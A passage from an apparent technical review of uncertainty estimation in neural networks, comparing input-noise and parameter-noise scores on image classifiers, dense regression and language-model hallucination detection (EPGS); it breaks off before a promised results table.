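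The softmax is also flat when it spreads probability over many tokens. Across 309 varied prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the radius had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability. Among 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, this correlation was only 0.08, and the radius correlated more strongly with the gap between the top two logits (0.62). A large radius can therefore mean that the model puts almost all the probability on one token or that it spreads the probability almost evenly over many.

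Measuring sensitivity in probabilities instead of logits can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose noise changes the logit $z$ by 2 at an input where $z=10$, and by 0.5 at an input where $z=0$. In logits, the output is four times as sensitive at the first input. In probabilities, the first-order changes are 0.00009 and 0.125, so the output is far more sensitive at the second. Both the first-order probability change and Wang and Ji's KL score contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as confidence rises.

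Logits don't saturate, but their scale is partly arbitrary. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last layer's weights in trained image classifiers by factors from 0.25 to 50. If the last layer has no bias terms, this multiplies every logit by the same factor and leaves every predicted class unchanged. They then altered CIFAR-10 images in 25 small adversarial steps. In one example, with a factor of 0.5, the loss rose steadily from the first step. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant and then rose sharply.

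This follows from the formula for the loss, which for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-sm})$ when the correct class originally leads by $m$ logits and the logits are multiplied by $s$. At $s=50$, saturation makes this smooth curve bend so sharply near $m=0$ that it almost has a kink. The loss is about 0.00005 when $m=0.2$ and about 5 when $m=-0.1$.

Multiplying the logits by 50 makes them 50 times as sensitive to small input changes, but makes most of the probabilities less sensitive. Sensitivity scores based on logits and probabilities therefore move in opposite directions, even though no predicted class has changed. Dividing the gap between the top two logits by the length of that gap's input gradient cancels the factor of 50 and gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

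### Random and worst-case directions

Even in an exactly linear network, random noise and adversarial changes test different properties. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input value produces an output change with a root-mean-square size of $\sigma\lVert J_x\rVert_F$, where $\lVert J_x\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm of $J_x$. The square of this norm is the sum of the squared singular values of $J_x$, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. An adversarial change follows the direction that the matrix stretches most.

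Suppose one Jacobian has singular values of 5 and 5, and another has 7 and 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{50}$, so they get the same score when tested with random noise. But the worst input change of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.5 for the first Jacobian and 0.7 for the second.

The difference between the effects of typical and worst-case input changes grows with the number of inputs. If a network has 3,072 input values and one output, only the part of a change along the gradient affects the output to first order. An adversarial change therefore moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same length (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072).

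Training choices can reduce the average response without adding data. Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with and without a penalty on the Frobenius norm. The penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 but barely changed test accuracy, which was 98.9% without it and 99.0% with it. In a noise test on the logits, the penalized network would appear about 30 times as stable, although both networks were trained on the same digits.

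Some adversarial examples are sensitive to random noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero with attacks designed to alter each image as little as possible. When they added random noise to the altered images, or compressed them slightly, accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The classifiers' predicted probabilities also had larger gradients and stronger curvature at the altered images than at ordinary ones, so a noise test could flag the altered images as unstable.

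This stops working if the attack changes the image more. Dziedzic and Krishnan also designed attacks to withstand random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, then tested the attacked images with other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% for unaltered images and 23.8% for the attacked ones.

### How far linearity extends in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested how Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters respond to changes well beyond small noise. They took a model's internal vector for the last token of a prompt, after the first layer, and moved it in a straight line toward the corresponding vector from another prompt. At 50 points along the line, they measured how far the final layer's output had moved. In a linear model, this distance would rise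 at a constant rate.

Between two sentences that differed only in their last word, "very" or "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then leveled off. A derivative taken at the start would have greatly underestimated the total change. Between sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the model's output.

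Plateaus develop during training. In models with random parameters, the output changed almost linearly along the path. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps between plateaus became steeper with more training and in larger models. Insensitivity to noise can therefore reflect something the model has learned, unlike the null directions that even an untrained network has.

The model may have learned something fairly simple, though. Among these pairs, those with the most gradual changes consistently shared their last token, while those with steep jumps ended in different tokens. Two unrelated passages ending in "the" could therefore appear to lie in the same region. A vector inside a plateau may have a stable output because the model recognizes the last token, even if the training data contain little evidence about how the passage continues.

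Plateaus are much larger than the regions in which a network is linear. Along a path in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues typically saw one plateau boundary, but hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates had opposite signs at the two ends. If 1,000 gates switched at evenly spaced points, each linear region would cover only about 0.1% of the path. The number of switches may be higher, because the count leaves out other layers and gates that switched back. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so these sign changes only approximate the kinks of a ReLU network. Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in several other model families but not in Gemma.

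A simpler test of linearity compares the effects of equal and opposite changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes such a comparison by Lindsey, who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vector into a sum of features. Removing a feature subtracts its contribution, and doubling the feature adds the same amount again. To first order, the two effects should be equal in size, but Lindsey found that removing a feature affected the model's performance significantly more than doubling it.

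### Flat minima and smooth functions

Other researchers have studied whether networks that tolerate parameter changes also tolerate input changes. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the inequality between the two Jacobians that holds for a dense first layer. They consider a network with one output that fits all $n$ training examples exactly, with squared error as the loss. The sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian, their measure of how sharp the minimum is, then equals the average of $\lVert J_\theta\rVert^2$ over the training set. It follows that

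$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert J_x(x_i)\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{\lVert W\rVert^2}{\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\lVert J_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix. A flat minimum, where this sum is small, therefore limits the average input sensitivity at the training examples.

To test the connection, Ma and Ying trained networks with different learning rates and batch sizes on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The average sizes of the two Jacobians were strongly correlated across these networks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) likewise reports a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness to adversarial changes across many networks trained on CIFAR-10.

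These correlations compare whole networks, but an epistemic uncertainty score has to compare inputs to a single network. Averages over a training set can't show whether the two Jacobians rise and fall together from one input to the next.

A flat minimum doesn't imply low epistemic uncertainty either, because the flatter the minimum, the wider the posterior over the parameters. For a model with one parameter, $n$ training examples with the same $J_\theta$, output noise of variance $s^2$ and no prior information, the posterior variance of the parameter is $s^2/(nJ_\theta^2)$. Multiplying this by $J_\theta^2$ gives the predictive variance at the training examples, $s^2/n$, which doesn't depend on $J_\theta$. Halving $J_\theta$ would therefore make the minimum flatter without changing the predictive variance.

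Walter and colleagues examine flatness at individual inputs. Their proof represents a change in the features entering the last layer as a matching change in that layer's weights, much as the exchange argument does, but it also bounds the higher-order error. For a network at a minimum of the loss, an input change of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2+\frac{km\,L^6}{24r^3}\,\delta^3.$$

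Here $\kappa$ measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The earlier layers stretch an input change by at most a factor of $L$, the feature vector has length at least $r$, and the last layer has $km$ weights.

Flatness reduces only the quadratic term. Suppose the loss is perfectly flat ($\kappa=0$), $L=r=1$, and the last layer connects 512 features to 10 classes. Even then, the bound guarantees that the loss rises by no more than 0.1 only for input changes shorter than about 0.08. The bound shows why local flatness can't guarantee stability at larger distances, though Walter and colleagues don't intend it as a tight practical guarantee.

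### Attacks that end in flat regions

For the usual classification loss, Walter and colleagues derive an exact formula for the sharpness at one input:

$$\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $w$ contains the last layer's weights, $\phi$ is the feature vector and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. When one class has a probability close to 1, $\kappa$ is close to zero unless the weights or features are very large. The formula doesn't involve the correct label, so a confidently wrong prediction can be just as flat as a confidently right one.

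Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) had earlier found such predictions very close to ordinary photographs. In *The Uncanny Valley*, they attacked four types of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each attack took ten steps and could change a pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose as the image approached the decision boundary. After about the third step it fell, eventually almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it leveled off. Adding noise to the final image would probably leave the wrong prediction unchanged.

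Training on adversarial examples moved these flat regions further from the original images. When Walter and colleagues allowed changes of up to 12/255, attacks on the networks trained against the largest changes never left sharp regions. Stronger attacks, with changes of up to 24/255 over 50 steps, could reach flat regions in adversarially trained networks too. In three language models, attacks rarely reached truly flat regions. Walter and colleagues suggest that this is because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts and the available attacks are weaker.

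*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that flatness guarantees robustness only within a limited radius, but argues that this is enough for fine-tuning because the parameters tend to stay near the original solution. Defending input noise on similar grounds would require showing that plausible parameter changes stay within the range where the first-order approximation is accurate.

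### Checking the approximation

Anyone who uses input noise can check whether it is small enough for the first-order argument to apply. The noise must also match the posterior, which this check doesn't establish.

The simplest check is to halve the perturbation. If the network responds linearly, the change in output also halves, and so does its standard deviation under random noise. The variance should fall to a quarter. Wang and Ji's KL score should also fall to a quarter, because its first-order term is zero.

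For a fixed direction, the deviation from exact halving also indicates the size of the second-order error. In the example $w^2x$, raising $w$ by 0.2 changes the output by 0.44, and raising it by 0.1 changes the output by 0.21. The larger change exceeds twice the smaller one by 0.02, and doubling this difference gives 0.04, the exact second-order error for a weight change of 0.2.

Checking for linearity by halving the perturbation can miss a nearby kink. For $\max(0,wx-1)$ with $w=1$ and $x=0.9$, raising the input by 0.08 or 0.04 leaves the output at zero, so the response looks linear. Raising it by 0.16 crosses the kink at $x=1$ and changes the output to 0.06, so doubling the perturbation is also worthwhile.

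One can check the first-order approximation by comparing the predicted change $J_x\Delta x$, computed from the network's derivatives, with the actual change, $f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)$. To test the exchange argument itself, one would draw a parameter change, solve for the matching input change, apply each separately and compare the outputs. Testing unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones is important because the score may rank inputs incorrectly if the approximation is accurate only for familiar ones.

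For a classifier, one can also repeat the noise test on the logits and see whether the inputs keep the same order. If the order changes a lot, the probability score partly reflects saturation. Users who can see only the probabilities can still run this test, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005 imply a difference of about 9.9. Users can't calculate this difference if the system has rounded the smaller probability to zero.

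## Tests on image models

Wang and Ji came closest to testing the exchange argument directly. They scored the same trained classifiers separately with input noise and with parameter noise. If input noise can replace parameter noise, the two scores should distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones about equally well. They do for some pairs of datasets, but for others one score works well while the other is close to guessing.

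### Input noise and parameter noise on the same networks

Wang and Ji trained classifiers on four datasets and measured how well each score detects images from a different source. They also scored the images by the entropy of the ordinary prediction, which needs no noise, and by a last-layer Laplace approximation, which needs the training data. The table's last column shows their own method, which combines parameter gradients with input noise. All values are AUROCs. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

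| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Input noise | Parameter noise | Entropy | Laplace | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.865 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
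| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.411 | 0.394 | 0.423 | 0.765 | 0.791 |

The close match on MNIST is weak evidence for the exchange argument, because entropy does just as well there. Two scores can also have the same AUROC but rank individual images differently. For example, if images A and B are familiar and C and D are unfamiliar, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C both give an AUROC of 1.

Input noise is 0.16 worse than parameter noise at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.35 better at detecting house numbers with the CIFAR-100 classifier. The standard deviations over three runs were at most about 0.02, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

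Wang and Ji tuned the amount of noise, $\sigma$, separately for each score. For small noise, the KL score is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so changing $\sigma$ multiplies every image's score by the same factor and leaves the AUROC unchanged. A poor choice of $\sigma$ could therefore have lowered the AUROC only if the noise was too large for the first-order argument to hold, or so small that the computation became inaccurate.

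The results therefore count against replacing equal-sized parameter noise with equal-sized input noise as a practical shortcut. They don't refute the claim that each small parameter change has some matching input change, since the matching changes could differ in size and direction from image to image. They also don't show which score is closer to the true epistemic uncertainty, because neither score uses the posterior.

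The Laplace column offers a rough check, since that method does fit a posterior, though only for the last layer. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, it detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.801, while parameter noise scores 0.510, about chance. Input noise reaches 0.865, but this can't be because it approximates parameter noise, which fails on the same task. When Wang and Ji used a vision transformer instead of the 152-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, parameter noise's AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.844.

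Scores from input noise may depend partly on how smooth an image is. Noise of a fixed size is larger relative to the contrast in a smooth image, and many photographs of house numbers show a few strokes on a plain background. If smooth images got higher scores for this reason, house numbers would be easier to detect among CIFAR photographs and the reverse task would be harder, which matches the table.

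The combined method has the highest AUROC in every row but one, where input noise leads by less than 0.001. Most of this performance comes from the gradients. Adding input noise raised the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.020 across all eight pairs of datasets that Wang and Ji tested.

It isn't especially fast either. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the combined method took 76 seconds, input noise 33, the Laplace approximation 23 and entropy 3. The gradient computations ran on one image at a time, so a better implementation could speed them up.

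### CUPID on medical images

Xu and Fan tested CUPID, their module for finding harmless feature changes, on a classifier that detects glaucoma in eye photographs. They used unfamiliar images from three datasets. The eye photographs in PAPILA are darker and redder than the training images, those in ACRIMA are cropped around the optic disc, and the images in CIFAR-10 are unrelated to eyes.

| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
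|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.379 | 0.717 | 0.983 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.733 | 0.869 | 0.887 |
| CUPID, epistemic, without the reward for deviation | 0.839 | 0.977 | 0.875 |

The epistemic score had the highest AUROC of all the methods Xu and Fan compared on both sets of eye photographs. However, they didn't compare it with deep ensembles, a standard baseline that the benchmark in *probly* runs with ten networks. Their Monte Carlo dropout was also mild, with one dropout layer near the end of the network removing 3% of the values on each of ten passes. If that layer acts on the 512 features that a ResNet-18 passes to its last layer, each pass removes only about 15 of them.

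The epistemic score detects CIFAR-10 images less well than the aleatoric score does. This is odd for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because these pictures of trucks and frogs are the least familiar images in the experiment. Xu and Fan explain that the aleatoric branch predicts high variance for features that are both unpredictable and rare in the training data. If so, the aleatoric score also responds to missing data, so the two scores don't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

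The small drop on PAPILA without the reward for deviation could be chance, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.032 with the reward and 0.017 without it. Without the reward, the module only has to return a feature that gives the same output, and the score measures how badly it fails. This resembles detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error, where a model learns to reproduce familiar data and does worse on anything else. CUPID could work for this reason even if input changes had no link to parameter changes.

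The epistemic score depends more on the aleatoric branch than on the reward for deviation. When Xu and Fan trained the epistemic branch without the aleatoric one, the AUROC on PAPILA fell to 0.771. They suggest that learning to predict variance gives the shared layers better features. Labels therefore influence the epistemic score indirectly, through the aleatoric branch.

They also tested whether the scores could pick out the classifier's mistakes. For glaucoma, the aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.769 for the epistemic score and 0.768 for Monte Carlo dropout. For HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs in seven classes, the epistemic score did best at 0.855, against 0.829 for dropout and 0.769 for the aleatoric score. The dropout figures come from a separately trained classifier, which made different mistakes, so the comparison with CUPID is inexact.

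Xu and Fan conclude that aleatoric uncertainty dominates in the glaucoma data and epistemic uncertainty in the skin data. This is plausible, since the glaucoma photographs are noisier and some skin conditions have few examples (the classes range from 142 to 6,705 images). But Xu and Fan didn't measure how many mistakes more data would remove, so the experiment can't confirm that each score measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to.

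The epistemic score also depends on where the module is placed in the network. Moving the module two stages earlier raised the score's AUROC for detecting the classifier's mistakes on skin lesions from 0.855 to 0.901. The epistemic uncertainty was the same in both cases, because the classifier and its training data did not change.

### Predicting a value for every pixel

Mi and colleagues tested three networks on dense regression, where a network predicts a value for every pixel. SRGAN and SRresnet sharpen images and differ in their training loss, and the third network estimates depth. The table shows the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each uncertainty score and the size of the actual error. According to their theory, this correlation can be at most about 0.8.

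| Method | SRGAN | SRresnet | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips of the input | 0.394 | 0.269 | 0.208 |
| Noise at a chosen layer | 0.288 | 0.216 | 0.288 |
| Dropout added after training | 0.376 | 0.303 | 0.284 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.379 | 0.322 | 0.134 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.326 | 0.206 | – |
| Network trained to predict its own error | 0.393 | 0.393 | – |

Methods that need no retraining often did as well as those that do. Rotations and flips beat the ensemble on both sharpening networks, and all three training-free methods beat Monte Carlo dropout on the depth task. The low figure for flips on the depth task is unsurprising, because a horizontal flip gives only two versions of each image.

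The advantage over ensembles looks even larger for whole images. With SRGAN, the correlation between an image's average uncertainty and its average error was 0.930 when uncertainty was estimated from rotations and flips, and 0.694 when it was estimated from the ensemble. With SRresnet, the correlations were 0.359 and 0.048. But the test set, Set14, has only 14 images.

These results don't show that rotations measure epistemic uncertainty better than an ensemble does. The best method on SRresnet was a network trained to predict a distribution for each pixel, which mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Many different sharp images shrink to the same small one, so much of the error in sharpening comes from detail that the input doesn't contain. If all the members of an ensemble learned the same sensible average, the ensemble would have low variance and large errors, and the low variance could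 correctly measure its epistemic uncertainty.

### What gradient scores take from the output

Scores based on parameter gradients were the forerunners of Wang and Ji's preferred method. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether these scores work because of the gradients. They found that much of the performance comes from the output probabilities, which are available without computing gradients.

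The algebra is simple for the last layer. Let $h$ be the feature vector entering it and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$. Raising the weight from feature $h_j$ to class $k$ changes the log-probability of label $y$ at a rate of $(1-p_k)h_j$ if $k=y$, and $-p_kh_j$ otherwise. The absolute values of these rates add up to $2(1-p_y)\lVert h\rVert_1$. Averaging over labels with their predicted probabilities gives the score that Igoe and colleagues call ExGrad:

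$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial W}\right\rVert_1=2\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_kp_k(1-p_k).$$

The sum depends only on the output probabilities and, like entropy, is larger when they are more evenly spread. It is 0.18 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.5 for two equal probabilities. The only other factor is the size of the feature vector.

Igoe and colleagues compared gradient scores with the output terms of those scores on all six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The best gradient score had an average AUROC of 0.926, while two scores based on the output probabilities alone reached 0.933 and 0.935. The differences are small, but they show the gradient wasn't needed on these datasets.

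They then designed a harder test of the idea that gradients reveal missing features. Their new score used the gradient for the test image together with one training image from each class, so that the network couldn't fit the new image just by changing its output for every input. If unfamiliar images require new features, gradients from the whole network should detect them better than gradients from the last layer alone. But the last layer alone did better, with an AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.787 for the whole network.

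On ImageNet, the distance between the predicted probabilities and equal probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.816. Multiplying it by the size of the feature vector, $\lVert h\rVert_1$, raised this to 0.864. The product is GradNorm, the gradient score from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), so the feature vector's size adds information, but computing it doesn't require a gradient. ExGrad did worse than its output term alone, at 0.694 against 0.799. A likely reason is that familiar images have larger feature vectors, which raise ExGrad, but more confident predictions, which lower it.

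This also suggests a weakness of equal-sized parameter noise. Adding such noise to the last layer's weights gives each logit a variance of $\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert_2^2$. If familiar images have larger feature vectors $h$, their logits vary more, although the training data should have made their predictions more certain. A posterior can correct for this, because the data narrow it in the directions that familiar features use. This may partly explain why the Laplace approximation did so much better than parameter noise on CIFAR-100.

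GradNorm is designed to be larger for familiar images, but Wang and Ji count a large value as a sign of uncertainty. They therefore report an AUROC of only 0.107 for GradNorm when the CIFAR-100 classifier has to detect house numbers. Reversing the ranking gives 0.893, slightly above the 0.881 of their combined method. On the other seven pairs, the reversed score would still be lower than the combined method's. Whether a large gradient indicates low or high uncertainty thus depends on how the score averages over labels.

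On CIFAR-100, ExGrad detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.504 for an output term from Igoe and colleagues. This suggests that information beyond the output probabilities helps. That information could come from feature size or from earlier layers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

ODIN, the earlier detector that inspired GradNorm, also changes the input. It shifts each image slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident, then uses the confidence on the shifted image as the score, rather than how much the confidence changed. The shift helps to detect unfamiliar images because it tends to widen the gap in confidence between them and familiar ones.

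### What each task tests

Researchers evaluate uncertainty scores on three tasks: detecting out-of-distribution inputs, detecting misclassified inputs, and active learning, where the score is used to choose which images people label next. None of these tasks tests epistemic uncertainty alone.

| Picture | Out-of-distribution? | Misclassified? | Would a label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, too blurred to recognize | No | Often | Hardly |
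| A dog of a breed rare in the training data | No | Often | Yes |
| A pizza | Yes | Always | Hardly, for telling cats from dogs |

A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would rank the rare dog above the blurred cat. A test for misclassified inputs would penalize that ranking if the classifier got the dog right and the cat wrong. A test for out-of-distribution inputs would count a high score for the dog as a false alarm, because both animals are labeled in-distribution. Active learning comes closest to the definition, because it rewards scores that find useful missing data. But a useful image must also resemble those the classifier will be used on later, and a batch of similar images may add little even if each is highly uncertain.

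Wang and Ji ran all three tests. To measure how well each score finds mistakes, they ranked predictions from least to most uncertain and calculated a measure of accuracy along the ranking that is higher when the mistakes come later. Entropy, which is not designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, averaged 0.902 over the four datasets, almost the same as the combined method's 0.904. Input noise averaged 0.869 and parameter noise 0.863.

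For active learning, they trained a small classifier on between 20 and 1,000 labeled images, depending on the dataset. In each of ten rounds, they added the images with the highest scores and retrained the classifier. Averaged over rounds and datasets, accuracy was 48.8% with the combined method, 47.5% with parameter noise, 46.5% with input noise and 46.0% with entropy. Entropy fell from near the top, as one would expect if it wastes labels on ambiguous images. But the Laplace approximation, the only one of these methods that fits a posterior, came last with 44.1%.

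Wang and Ji didn't include random selection as a baseline, so this experiment doesn't show whether any of the scores helped. Most of the combined method's lead came from MNIST, where its standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points. As they retrained the classifier on more and more data, they measured its accuracy but not whether the uncertainty scores fell, which would have tested the definition more directly.

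### Attempts to isolate epistemic uncertainty

Benchmarks of uncertainty disentanglement test whether a method's epistemic score responds to epistemic uncertainty and ignores aleatoric uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found none that did this reliably. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions, whose uncertainty the entropy formula splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all twelve, including deep ensembles, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven.

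Some correlation is legitimate because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network should know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Others dispute correlation as a test. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a proof that two valid estimates must correlate strongly if noise and lack of knowledge occur in the same places. On this view, a better test is to change only the true aleatoric uncertainty and check whether the epistemic estimate stays the same. A pretrained model fails this test too. The paper reports a correlation of 0.985 between the model's epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

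Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty by measuring how well each method detects ImageNet photographs with mild artificial corruptions, such as blur. They tested aleatoric uncertainty by comparing each method's scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each photograph. The Mahalanobis method makes a small adversarial change to the input, which helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and then measures the image's distance from the training features. It was the best at detecting corruption, and its scores showed no correlation with human disagreement.

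The Mahalanobis method's lead may not show that its score isolates epistemic uncertainty. It was the only method tuned on corruptions of exactly this strength, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. Blur also removes information from a photograph, so even a perfect aleatoric score should detect some of the corrupted images.

The same benchmark is a reason for caution about results on small images. DDU matched or beat an ensemble in Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, but it was the worst method in the benchmark at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. On nine of 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Wang and Ji tested their scores only on small images, and the benchmark's 19 methods didn't include random input noise, so neither source shows how well random input noise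 would work on ImageNet.

Image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, has a similar problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, ValUES, the theoretically correct measure of uncertainty often didn't perform best. ValUES used test-time augmentation to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and ensembles to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but never combined them, so it couldn't show how the two estimates affect each other. It also simulated aleatoric uncertainty with random label flips, which a very simple addition to the model could reproduce perfectly.

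A more direct test requires data for which the true uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, so each method's estimates can be compared with the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The datasets are tables rather than images, but input noise works on tables too. One could score every case with input noise and check whether the ranking follows the true epistemic uncertainty, instead of using mistakes or unfamiliar images as a proxy for it.

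## Tests on language models and robot policies

Changing one word of a question may change the right answer, whereas adding a little noise to a photograph rarely changes what it shows. One solution is to reword the question in a way that keeps the right answer the same, as Song and colleagues do for Inv-Entropy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) interprets substantial changes in the outputs after small changes to the input as high epistemic uncertainty, much as Wang and Ji do with noisy images. Another solution is to keep the words and add noise to their embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts the tokens of a text. Liew and colleagues do this in Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), which applies the exchange between input and parameter changes to language models.

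Liew and colleagues use EPGS to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They are mainly interested in "stubborn" hallucinations, where a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. They define these as cases where small noise in the embeddings barely changes the model's output probabilities, as measured by the average KL divergence. This measure is almost the same as Wang and Ji's score, but with the two predictions in the opposite order. Liew and colleagues accept that outputs are just as stable for well-established facts, so output stability can't separate stubborn errors from facts. They instead measure how the noise changes a parameter gradient.

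### Gradients instead of outputs

The model first answers the question. A separate program then picks out the main entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" in a reply about who directed *Inception*. Liew and colleagues treat the answer as if it were correct and compute the loss on the entity's tokens, which is small if the model gave them a high probability. They take the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, once with the original embeddings ($g$) and once after adding Gaussian noise to them ($g'$). The score is

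$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g,g')\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is therefore high when the original gradient is large and the noise changes its direction a lot.

EPGS is based on the idea that learning a fact from many contexts leaves a model in a flat region of the loss, while memorizing an error from a few examples leaves it in a sharp one. The gradient can reveal this difference even when the output hardly changes. Suppose the loss rises by $\tfrac12\lambda\nu^2$ when a parameter changes by $\nu=0.001$. If the curvature $\lambda$ is 1,000, the loss rises by only 0.0005, but the gradient rises from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is 10, the loss rises by 0.000005 and the gradient rises to only 0.01.

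### From embedding noise to a weight change

Liew and colleagues connect embedding noise to curvature in the parameters by following the noise through the network. Noise $\delta$ in the embeddings shifts the vector $h$ that enters a weight matrix $W$ in the last block by $\Delta h\approx J_\Phi\,\delta$, where $J_\Phi$ is the Jacobian of all the earlier layers. As at a dense first layer, the weight change $\Delta W=W\,\Delta h\,h^\top/\lVert h\rVert^2$ has the same effect on the output of $W$ as the shift in $h$. This matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of $h$.

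They then assume that the trained parameters are a minimum of the loss for this question, so that the gradient there is zero. After a small parameter change $\nu$, the gradient is about $H\nu$, where $H$ is the Hessian of this loss. Substituting $\Delta W$ for $\nu$ gives

$$\lVert g'\rVert\ \lesssim\ \lambda_{\max}(H)\cdot\frac{\lVert W\rVert K}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and $K$ is the most that the earlier layers can stretch a small change in the embeddings. If the loss is flat, the gradient after adding noise must be short. If the loss is sharp, the gradient may be long, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

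The zero-gradient assumption conflicts with the score, because if $g$ is zero, $S$ is zero for every question, however sharp the loss. In practice $g$ isn't zero, because training minimizes the total loss over all the data, not the loss on one answer the model has just produced, so the bound doesn't hold as stated. The bound also limits the length of $g'$, which cancels out of the cosine.

There is another gap between the weight change and the gradient. For one token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $u\,h^\top$, where $u$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. With noise, it becomes $u'(h+\Delta h)^\top$, so

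$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(u,u')\cdot\cos(h,\,h+\Delta h).$$

If the matching weight change were used instead of the noise, the gradient would be $u'h^\top$, and the second cosine would be 1. The two changes have the same effect on the output of $W$ but give different gradients. EPGS therefore partly measures how far the noise turns the internal vector $h$, which is different from the curvature of the loss.

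### How well EPGS finds wrong answers

Liew and colleagues tested EPGS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, three language models with published weights. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), real Google queries (Natural Questions) and short arithmetic problems (SVAMP). EPGS had the highest AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

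To isolate errors that the model repeats, they also sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers agreed in meaning. The table shows the Llama-3 results for EPGS and the best of six other methods.

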